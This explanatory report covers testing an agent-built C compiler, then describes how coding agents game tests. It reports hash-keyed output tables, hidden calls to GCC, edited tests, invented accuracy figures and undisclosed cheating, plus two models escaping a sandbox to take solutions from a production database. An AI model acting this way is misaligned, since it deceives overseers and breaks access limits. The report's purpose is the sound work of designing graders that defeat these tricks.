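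The calculation assumes that the programs are independent draws from one generator with fixed settings, that nobody changes the compiler during the run, and that every miscompilation shows up in the comparison. If 10% of the Csmith programs never finished, only about 180,000 were real tests, and the limit rises to about 1.7 in 100,000.

The tester also mustn't have chosen the run because it was clean. A tester who repairs a compiler until it survives a night of testing will always finish with a clean night. A compiler that fails on 1 program in 100,000 has about a 14% chance of passing 200,000 tests, and each further night of testing gives it another chance. Regehr used YARPGen in this repair loop, so the limit from its clean run deserves some caution. The Csmith run came afterwards and was apparently the only one, so this problem doesn't affect it.

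The limit applies to the combined rate of all remaining bugs, not to their number. A thousand bugs that each affect one program in 100 million would together cause only one failure in 100,000. Such rare bugs are normal. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one bug might affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and a third 0.0001%. A run of 200,000 tests would hit these bugs on average 2,000, 20 and 0.2 times, and would have about an 82% chance of missing the rarest.

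They also tested whether YARPGen could rediscover 22 LLVM crashes it had found before, running its latest version for 72 hours on a machine with 32 threads. Thirteen of the crashes never occurred. Of the other nine, one occurred 57,029 times and two occurred only once each. A longer run than Regehr's could therefore miss most of the bugs in a compiler, including bugs that the same tool had already found.

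### Bugs outside a generator's range

All these figures describe programs from one generator. In July 2019, Regehr tweeted that LLVM had passed a million Csmith tests overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. By the rule of three, LLVM's failure rate on Csmith programs was probably below 3 in a million. *CSMITHEDGE* quotes the tweet as a sign that compilers become "immune" to a generator.

Other generators still found bugs. CsmithEdge, a modified Csmith, relaxes some safety rules and removes unnecessary wrappers, then uses other tools to filter out programs with undefined behaviour. It found seven new miscompilations that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. *GrayC*, by Even-Mendoza, Sharma and colleagues, altered existing programs and kept the ones that ran new parts of the compiler. It reports 30 confirmed bugs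 in compilers and code-analysis tools, all of which extensive runs of Csmith missed. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a version of YARPGen rewritten to test loops, which found 122 bugs in several compilers, including GCC and LLVM.

This is consistent with the result of the million tests, since LLVM was reliable on Csmith programs. Developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith could find, and the remaining bugs were mostly ones it could not find. Compiling programs from the first version of YARPGen, with its standard settings, ran only about 34% of the lines in LLVM's source code, compared with 88% for LLVM's own unit tests.

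A clean result also goes out of date as the compiler changes. The industry project RISE runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously against GCC because GCC's developers keep adding code, and the runs still find bugs that GCC's test suite misses. CCC's agents often broke working features while adding new ones, so a clean run on one version of such a compiler would be little evidence that the next version is correct.

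Neither tool that Regehr used covers all of C. As described in 2011, Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings, dynamic memory allocation, recursion, function pointers or unions, though later versions support unions. It doesn't try to test functions with a variable number of arguments, such as `printf`. The first version of YARPGen leaves out function calls, pointer arithmetic, strings and dynamic memory, and supports loops and floating-point numbers only experimentally.

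Both tools would miss some of CCC's known faults. They generate only valid programs, so they can't reveal that CCC accepts invalid arithmetic on structs. They don't generate `asm goto`, so they can't expose the faulty jump-table references that stopped one Linux kernel from linking. The enormous slowdown in SQLite didn't change any query results, so comparing outputs wouldn't detect it.

Regehr had thought it quite possible that CCC was "irrevocably specialized for its initial testing environment", with a design that couldn't handle C code in general. The experiment is good evidence against this for integer arithmetic, structs, arrays and ordinary control flow, because after 11 repairs neither tool could find a failure in a night of testing. If CCC's design had fitted only its original tests, the repairs would probably have kept causing new failures.

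The evidence is weaker for the parts of C that Csmith and YARPGen don't cover. CCC compiles large programs that use strings, function pointers and dynamic memory, and SQLite gave the right answers in a few dozen operations. But CCC could already boot Linux before the repairs, when it still miscompiled a simple division. Regehr has no doubt that more basic bugs remain in the uncovered parts of C. He considers CCC impressive in some ways but not even a useful prototype by the standards of production compilers.

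### Agents that write the generator

Csmith and YARPGen took years to develop. This was one reason why, once they stopped finding bugs in a compiler, it could be a while before another generator found more. Coding agents have made new generators much easier to develop. The compiler engineer Justin Lebar tried this approach on ptxas, the closed-source compiler that produces machine code for Nvidia's graphics processors, and describes the results in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026).

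In January 2026, Lebar and Codex wrote a generator for one part of LLVM, and it exposed five bugs in a few weeks. In May, Lebar had newer models write one for ptxas and never looked at the generator's code. The agent decided which instructions to test and which sequences of them were free of undefined behaviour. It also reduced the failing programs, often spending an hour or more on one. Because nobody outside Nvidia can fix ptxas, the agent changed the generator after finding each bug to avoid finding the same one again.

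After three days, Lebar had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80. Several may share a cause, so there are probably fewer bugs than programs. Many of the programs reduced to fairly normal-looking sequences of instructions. The same approach found bugs at a similar rate in the part of LLVM that produces code for AMD's graphics processors, and AMD soon fixed five of them. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, a few days of this work cost around $1,000.

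The number for ptxas can't be compared with CCC's 11 bugs because the generators and languages were different, and Lebar counted failing programs while Regehr counted repairs. But Nvidia's customers had used ptxas for years, and within days a new generator still produced dozens of programs that ptxas miscompiled. A clean run with well-known tools is therefore weaker evidence than it once was, since anyone who depends on a compiler can now have a different generator written.

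Lebar's generators also eventually needed hours to find each new bug. Lebar then asked Claude to start 50 agents at a time and have them read LLVM's source code for AMD processors. They reported a bug every four minutes, and almost two a minute in the code for x86. This cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. The reports were less reliable than failing programs because the agents had to judge what counted as a bug and were sometimes wrong. The bugs were also less serious on average.

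Lebar had checked only about 30 of the reports at the time of writing, but one of them described a bug that random testing would have struggled to find. Programs that do several things at once use "atomic" stores, which write a value in a single step so that no other part of the program can see it half-written. LLVM could split one of these into two ordinary stores. The resulting program would nearly always work, corrupting data only if something else used the value between the two writes. Csmith and YARPGen test programs that do one thing at a time and compare a checksum at the end, so they could run indefinitely without detecting the bug.

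## How do agents game the tests of a compiler?

A faulty compiler can pass its tests because they are too few or too narrow, or because the agent that wrote it satisfied them without doing the work they were meant to measure. Researchers call the second gaming the tests, or reward hacking.

### Ways to pass without compiling

The crudest method is to hard-code the expected outputs. The programs in a conformance suite don't change, so an agent can write a "compiler" that recognises each test file and produces an executable that prints the right answer. Such a compiler passes the whole suite but can't compile any other program.

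An agent can also write a real compiler that handles only what the tests contain. For example, if 3 and 10 are the only constants the tests divide by, the agent could hard-code instructions for those two divisions and leave division by 7 broken.

An agent can also pass the work to an existing compiler. A short script that runs GCC and returns the result would pass nearly any test of a C compiler, including new random programs, but the score would measure GCC's correctness instead of the agent's work. Agents that repair software can also submit someone else's fix. Cursor, a code editor company, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of real bugs whose fixes are public. The model solved 91.2% of the tasks under the usual conditions and 82.0% when Cursor blocked access to the known fixes.

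Finally, an agent can alter the tests or the program that scores them. It might delete a failing test or change the expected result. Even if the agent can't edit the test files, its compiler can interfere with the scoring, because it translates each test's check along with the rest of the program. For example, a compiler that turned every call to `abort` into a successful exit would pass GCC's self-checking torture tests even when the compiled programs computed wrong results.

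Scoring programs are often easy to defeat. Researchers built an agent to attack the scoring of eight well-known tests for AI agents, and it got 100% on six of them without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

### Gaming, overfitting and inability

Suppose a compiler passes all its tests, which divide only by 3 and 10, and then gets a division by 7 wrong in a new program. The agent may have noticed that the tests use only those two divisors and deliberately written code for them alone. It may instead have tried to write a general method, made a mistake that doesn't affect 3 or 10, and stopped when the tests passed. This is overfitting, with no attempt to deceive. Or the agent may be unable to write correct division code.

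The new program fails in the same way in all three cases, so the failure alone can't show which one happened. The compiler's code may settle the question, since a table of stored answers has no honest purpose. The agent's written reasoning can also help, as can its response to a test that divides by 7. An agent that merely overfitted can usually repair the general method, while one that lacks the ability will keep failing or break something else.

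### SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure gaming on a large scale by comparing two sets of tests. They wrote 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Their own solutions, which ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines, passed every test.

For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A held-out set combined the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests covered selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results, while one held-out query could do all three. Zhao and colleagues defined the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates:

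Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents tested were GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and several other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in the open-source tool OpenCode. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to continue from.

Nearly all the agents finished with almost perfect scores on the visible tests but much lower scores on the held-out tests. The gap for Opus 4.6, the model that wrote CCC, was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer program chose versions. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, and giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gaps.

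The gaps also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), so size doesn't predict the gap on any particular task well.

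In the most blatant case, from the C compiler task, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler calculated a hash of the source file, a number that serves as a fingerprint, used it to look up the stored output, and wrote assembly code that printed that output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

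Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex also produced the table, but the outer program selected this cheat over the genuine compiler by the ordinary rule of keeping the version with the highest visible score.

Zhao and colleagues inspected other programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate.

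### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as reward hacking, but a weak agent that isn't gaming the tests would have a gap too. If its code gets each feature right 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the code will pass only about 77% (0.95⁵) of tests that combine five features, 18 points below its pass rate on single features. Weaker agents make more mistakes and larger systems have more parts that must work together, so ordinary mistakes could also explain why the gap grows as models get weaker and tasks get larger.

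A SpecBench experiment supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, so that agents could see and fix those failures. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. If the agents had only lacked feedback, the extra tests should have helped more consistently.

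The held-out score is more informative than the gap, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some of the agents' attempts at the C compiler scored zero because they didn't work, while the median gap on that task was 55 points.

Zhao and colleagues also ran CCC on the C compiler tests. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap arises because 61 of the held-out programs are invalid C that a compiler should reject, while the visible tests cover features of valid C. A compiler that compiled every valid program correctly but never rejected anything would have a gap of about 20 points. CCC's gap can't come from gaming the visible tests, because its agents never had them.

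CCC passed more than 97% of the valid programs, which implies that it failed at least 43 of the 61 tests that use invalid programs. For example, it accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a `break` outside any loop. Jones had found the same weakness but gave no counts. The 83.3% score probably overstates how well CCC works, since 150 of the held-out programs come from GCC's torture tests, which CCC's developers had used throughout development.

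Zhao and colleagues describe CCC as the product of continuous human supervision and conclude that reward hacking affects human-guided projects too. But the agents Carlini used to build CCC worked largely unattended, so it is a poor example of a human-guided project.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A different experimental design avoids confusing gaming with inability by using tests that contradict the specification, which no honest solution can pass. For example, if someone changed the test for the Ubuntu compiler's bug to require 1 to be greater than 255, a compiler could pass only by breaking the rules of C.

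*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applied this idea to 349 repair tasks from real Python projects and 103 shorter programming problems. (Carlini later ran the CCC project.) Each task had two versions. One changed a single expected result in the tests, and the other kept the original check but added a second that contradicted it. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, put the specification first, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

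With one expected test result changed, the ideal pass rate on the repair tasks was zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. On the shorter problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that recognised the test and returned the expected result. When two checks required the same value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a Python object that counted as equal to any string. A compiler that disables `abort` cheats in a similar way. Another agent's program counted the test's calls and gave a different answer on the second one.

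Passing one of these tests proves that the agent departed from the specification, but not that it meant to cheat. When the specification and the tests disagree, an agent may believe that the tests reflect what the user wants. Replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with contradictory checks, but only from 66% to 54% on the corresponding repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one violation as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. *CheatBench* (2026), a later set of tests, leaves out obviously impossible tasks because an agent might treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it.

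### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one, the agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

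Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same original training as R1-Zero, cheated in only 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

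Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. No model cheated less on these. The cheating rate rose to 19.6% for o3, 22.3% for R1-Zero and 1.2% for Opus 4.5, although the Opus increase is too small to be significant on its own. The tasks had a 15-minute time limit, while CCC took two weeks, so a low cheating rate on them is only weak evidence that a model will write a whole compiler without cheating.

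Among the exploits where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification. The models often described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so they chose it knowingly but didn't necessarily consider it cheating.

### Rates for newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly have gamed a compiler's tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, it cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems, and on 37.5% when the instructions told it not to. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, cheated on 37.5% without that instruction and 20.0% with it.

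*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives stronger evidence of deliberate gaming. Seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of the runs counted as reward hacking. The agents frequently submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. In July, METR, which measures what AI models can do, gave up on finding a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that none of its numbers was "a robust measurement" of them.

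Other evaluators published rates during 2026, each with its own idea of cheating:

- AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models hacking exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists how often they tried to get round those rules.
- For *CheatBench*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety planted opportunities such as an answer key and counted breaches of common-sense norms. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the results.
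- The security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios, which TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible.

| Evaluator | Cheating rates |
|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
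| Center for AI Safety | Grok 78%, Gemini 75%, DeepSeek 75%, Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Claude Opus 5.5 11% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do well on tests for cheating, but their cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and 11% of the Center for AI Safety's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. None of the four evaluators reported rates for writing compilers.

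The studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did. AISI found no connection, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In SpecBench, the stronger models had smaller gaps. Much of this disagreement disappears if the SpecBench gap mostly reflects inability, which falls as models improve.

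### Did CCC's agents game their tests?

Lattner gave three examples of design choices in CCC that seemed aimed at passing tests. In the first, the optimiser reads assembly text back in instead of working on an intermediate language. This is clumsy, but it isn't gaming, because it doesn't help CCC pass more tests.

Lattner's second example is that the parser recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong. A good parser continues after a mistake in the source so that it can report later ones too. Tests made of valid programs don't check error recovery, so the agents had little reason to work on it and neglected it.

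The third example is the closest to a compiler that handles only what its tests contain. Lattner writes that CCC doesn't appear to parse system headers and instead hard-codes the items its tests need. He considers this the main sign that CCC won't work well on programs outside its test suite. But the "hello world" bug suggests that CCC did read at least some system headers. The fixed list of GCC versions behind that bug is a milder case of fitting the compiler to the machines it was tested on.

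Lattner's examples suggest overfitting more than deliberate gaming. Regehr's random testing suggests that CCC also works on programs outside its own tests.

CCC's clearest shortcut is using GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86. Carlini disclosed this when announcing the compiler and called it cheating. The boot test gives the same result whether CCC or GCC compiles that code, so someone who knew only that the kernel boots would conclude that CCC can compile all of the kernel's C code. Readers know from Carlini's disclosure that on x86 CCC compiles only the 32-bit and 64-bit code. CompCert's developers likewise say which steps their proof leaves out.

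METR took a similar view of GPT-5.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and made the cheating public.

Developers can't rely on an agent to disclose its cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An agent that considers calling GCC a reasonable solution may never mention it, so developers have to look for such calls.

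## How can a grader make gaming fail?

A grader can make secret calls to GCC fail by scoring the agent's compiler on a machine that doesn't have GCC. This is safer than searching the code for the calls, because the agent may have hidden them. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR and the research group Epoch AI released in June 2026, uses measures of this kind against most of the known ways to game a test.

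### How MirrorCode blocks cheating

In MirrorCode, an agent must rewrite a whole command-line program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters and cryptography tools. One is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to reproduce gotree. The agent gets the documentation, some of the tests and the original program, which it can run with any arguments.

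The easiest way to cheat would be to submit a short script that runs the original program. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox for scoring, where the original isn't installed. Removing the original doesn't help if another installed program does the same job. For example, a submitted C compiler could still call Clang on a machine without GCC.

The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the original's source code. It may still remember some of that code from training.

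An agent could also store the expected outputs in a table. MirrorCode holds out 34% of its tests on average, so a table built from the visible tests would pass about 66% and fail the rest. Held-out tests are less likely to catch code that is too narrow, because they resemble the visible tests and may have the same gaps.

Epoch AI scores agents' work outside the sandbox where they produce it, to stop them from tampering with the scoring. It compares the recorded output with the original's. Comparing output would also defeat a compiler that turns `abort` into a successful exit, as long as the test programs print their results instead of checking the results themselves.

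A task counts as solved only if the output matches exactly on every test, so an agent gets no credit for handling the easy cases and faking the rest. But an agent that makes one honest mistake also gets no credit. The best versions of gotree don't count as solved because they failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rare case in a little-used command. A correct but extremely slow program would still pass, unless the grader adds a time limit.

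Finally, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version of the benchmark. That is good evidence about the agents it tried, but a more capable one might escape the sandbox. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models did this in another test, ExploitGym, after OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. They broke out of OpenAI's research environment, guessed that the hosting company Hugging Face might have the solutions, and took them from its production database. Graders therefore shouldn't keep answers on any machine that the agent might reach, even by breaking in.

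At MirrorCode's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests for four more. These scores probably went out of date quickly, since the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, so its scores can't be compared with those from June.

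### ProgramBench and the problem of undiscoverable behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) sets a similar task with 200 programs, including FFmpeg, SQLite and tinycc, a small C compiler. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program but never sees any tests.

Another agent created the hidden tests by trying many different inputs on each original program and recording what the program did, a form of fuzzing. This agent could read the source code. It checked which lines its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the others. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. On average, they ran 79.7% of a program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. In a stricter comparison on 12 projects that had good tests of the whole program, the generated tests averaged 62% and the developers' tests 66%.

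None of the nine models in the first results, from May 2026, solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. About a week later, GPT-5.5 solved one of the easiest tasks, a terminal animation called cmatrix. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (June 2026), John Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half, and named tinycc among the hardest tasks.

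It is surprising that the same model could solve 56% of one benchmark and 0% of the other, but the conditions were very different:

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests visible to the agent | About 66% | None |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Example of cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
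| Opus 4.7's solve rate at launch | 56% | 0% |

The limits can't explain much of ProgramBench's low scores, because the agents ended 98.1% of the runs themselves. Without visible tests, they probably didn't detect what they had missed. MirrorCode gives agents a tool that runs the visible tests, so they can keep working until those pass.

Both benchmarks require a perfect score, which is hard to get with hundreds of tests. If a program passes each of 770 tests with probability 99.5%, independently, its chance of passing all of them is only

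0.995⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 2%

At 99.9% per test, the chance rises to 46%. A solve rate of zero is therefore compatible with programs that mostly work.

The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some hidden tests require behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. It gives the hypothetical example of a program that works normally until it receives one particular string, then does something different. An agent that could only run the program would almost certainly never try that string, but a test writer who read the source would know about it. The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data. According to the post, the hidden tests use two seqtk subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent.

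Yang, Lieret and colleagues had considered this problem. Their paper reports an audit of all 200 tasks that found no test using an undocumented option or subcommand. They also argue that an agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program. That is true, but it helps only if the agent knows which command to run. The post contradicts the audit on seqtk, and if the post is right, the audit missed at least one case. Anyone can check by comparing the tests for the subcommands named in the post with the documentation.

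Even so, the title is overstated. One unfair task can't explain why nine models failed all 200 tasks, and GPT-5.5 soon showed that at least one was possible.

A commenter on the post was also concerned that about 10% of the generated tests for one program had been set aside because the original failed them. This is less worrying, since Yang, Lieret and colleagues deliberately discard such tests because a test that the original fails can't correctly describe what the original does. The failures do suggest that the agent writing the tests made plenty of mistakes, so graders need this check.

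ProgramBench also provides evidence for cutting off internet access. In a separate experiment, four models had internet access and were told not to cheat. Nine language models then judged the record of each run. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the original program's source code.

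The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models that cheated most. In one 5-to-4 vote, the majority held that an agent must not get the source code from the hosting site SourceForge, while the minority thought the rules prohibited only GitHub. If agents have no internet access, nobody has to decide which websites the rules prohibit.

### A protocol for grading a C compiler

The following protocol combines measures from several benchmarks with lessons from the tests of CCC. No published benchmark seems to use all of it. Suppose an agent has written a C compiler in Rust and the grader wants to know how well it works.

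The instructions for a program-rebuilding task in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) forbid the agent from wrapping the original program, copying it with a build script, or calling an external tool. A grader can enforce similar rules by controlling what is installed on each machine. The first machine, which builds the compiler from the agent's source code, has the Rust tools but no C compiler that a build script could copy. The grader then moves only the finished executable to a second machine for scoring, as in MirrorCode. The second machine has no Rust tools, because otherwise the agent's program could translate C into Rust and use the Rust compiler to finish the job.

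The scoring machine has no other compiler and no internet access. It needs the C library and its header files, since ordinary C programs can't print without them. The assignment determines whether it also has an assembler and a linker. A compiler meant to have no dependencies, like CCC, should get neither.

The machine where the agent develops the compiler needs similar care. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for writing tests, had to change its tasks in July 2026 because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up existing fixes. When the project's history didn't contain a fix, they sometimes searched the source files of installed packages. The grader should therefore remove any package that contains a C compiler's source. If the agent needs to know a test program's correct output while it works, it can send the program to a service that compiles and runs it elsewhere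 with GCC and returns only the output.

Some tests can't run without another compiler. Building Linux, for example, involves compiling small helper programs that run on the build machine, and the grader may want GCC to handle those. The grader can then record every program that starts, using a tool such as `strace`. This record would have shown CCC calling GCC for the 16-bit startup code. It wouldn't reveal another compiler built into the agent's executable as a library, because using a library doesn't start a new program, so someone still has to look through the source for large blocks of unexplained data. This method doesn't come from any of the benchmarks.

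After the agent submits its compiler, the grader draws a secret random number, called a seed, and Csmith and YARPGen use it to generate **fresh random programs** as tests. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses secret seeds in a similar way to test agents that speed up numerical code. The seed must come from a huge range. If it were between 1 and 1,000, an agent could generate every possible test in advance.

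On a third machine, the grader compiles each program with GCC and Clang and runs both versions to get the expected output. It drops any program whose two outputs differ or that runs too long. If the agent's compiler then miscompiles none of 3,000 programs, its failure rate on such programs is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three.

Some tests should combine several features, as Zhao and colleagues did in SpecBench to simulate real use of the software. Randomly generated programs already combine loops, structs and integer arithmetic in unusual ways, so a grader can save handwritten tests for what the generators leave out. For example, one test might sort an array of strings with a recursive function that takes a pointer to the comparison function.

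**Invalid programs.** CCC accepted many invalid programs, so the grader needs tests that a compiler should reject. To be fair, the tests should accept a warning as well as an error, because for most violations C only requires the compiler to issue some message. But a compiler that printed a warning about every file would then pass. Each invalid program therefore needs a valid twin:

```c
int half(int x) { return x / 2; }

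int bad(void)  { return half(8, 2); }  /* too many arguments */
int good(void) { return half(8); }     /* valid */
```

The two calls go into separate files. The compiler passes only if it issues a diagnostic for the first and compiles the second correctly without that diagnostic. A compiler that accepted everything or rejected everything would get half of the individual files right but none of the pairs.

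**Altered copies of public tests.** The agent's model may have seen GCC's torture tests in training, so the grader should also use versions with different names, function order and constants. *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025) tests code-writing models in a similar way, by changing what a task requires while keeping the wording similar. It then looks for models that do worse but still give nearly the original answer.

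A grader can test a compiler on altered copies of the public tests. Renaming a variable defeats a table that recognises files by their hash, like the one Codex wrote in SpecBench. Changing a constant can expose a compiler that divides correctly only by the numbers in the public tests. It may also change the answer or introduce undefined behaviour, so the grader has to recompute the expected results with GCC and Clang. A compiler that passes 99% of the originals but 70% of the copies has probably been fitted to the originals.

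The grader should also rewrite the torture tests that are executed so that they print the values they compute, and compare those values on another machine. These tests usually print nothing and report success through the exit code, so a dummy compiler could pass most of them by ignoring the source and always producing a program that does nothing and exits successfully. ProgramBench addresses a similar problem by discarding, before use, any test that a dummy program can pass.

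**Optimisation settings.** A compiler may ignore the optimisation setting, as CCC does. The grader can detect this by compiling a sample of programs at each setting and comparing the machine code. If the code is the same at every setting, each program should count as one test, not one per setting. An agent could defeat this check by adding a useless instruction at `-O2`, so if the assignment asks for an optimising compiler, the grader should also time the compiled programs. Budanaz and colleagues have a separate judge do the timing and count a speedup only if it passes a statistical test.

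A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggested adding a second language model that reads both the original and the new code and tries to write a test that the new code fails. For a C compiler, GCC and Clang could supply the right answer, so the second model would need only the agent's code. It could target suspicious parts, such as a special case for one constant, that random programs might take months to reach. The grader would have to check the model's tests for undefined behaviour.

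### What strict grading costs

Hidden tests gradually become less useful if the agent learns its scores. Suppose an agent submits 50 versions of a compiler, each of which would handle 90% of all possible test programs correctly. On 100 hidden tests, the versions will score 90 on average, but if their results are independent, the best of them will typically score about 96 by luck. An agent that keeps that version will appear to have improved its compiler, but the version's expected score on a fresh set of 100 tests is still 90.

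Budanaz and colleagues use two secret seeds to deal with this. The agent can ask for practice scores on inputs from one seed, but its final grade comes from the other. They describe three sets of rules: unlimited practice scores and submissions, unlimited practice scores with one submission, or one submission with no practice scores. They recommend the second for comparing agents. The same method would work for a compiler, with one seed generating random programs for practice and the other generating them for the grade. Handwritten tests make this harder because somebody has to write a new set each time.

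Publishing a benchmark also makes its tests less reliable, since later models may train on them. Epoch AI has released 22 of MirrorCode's programs and keeps three private.

When a task requires a perfect score, a single unfair test, one that checks behaviour the agent has no way to discover, makes the task impossible for an honest agent. An agent that looked up the source code, or remembered it from training, could still pass, so the unfair test favours the behaviour that the grader is trying to rule out.

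The C standard is public, so an agent writing a C compiler doesn't have to discover the rules by experiment. But a careless grader can still test for things the standard leaves open, such as the order in which a program calls two functions or the wording of an error message. Requiring GCC and Clang to agree removes many of these tests, though not all, since both may make the same choice.

Floating-point arithmetic is another source of unfair tests. C lets a compiler calculate intermediate results with extra precision, so two correct compilers can produce programs whose answers differ in the last digit. MirrorCode's exact comparison would fail one of them. Budanaz and colleagues require integers to match exactly but accept a floating-point result x if it is close enough to the reference:

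|x − x_ref| ≤ atol + rtol × |x_ref|

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance proportional to the size of the answer. If both are 0.000001, an answer near 1,000 may be off by about 0.001. A large tolerance can hide a miscompilation, so a grader should use the smallest one that correct compilers still pass.

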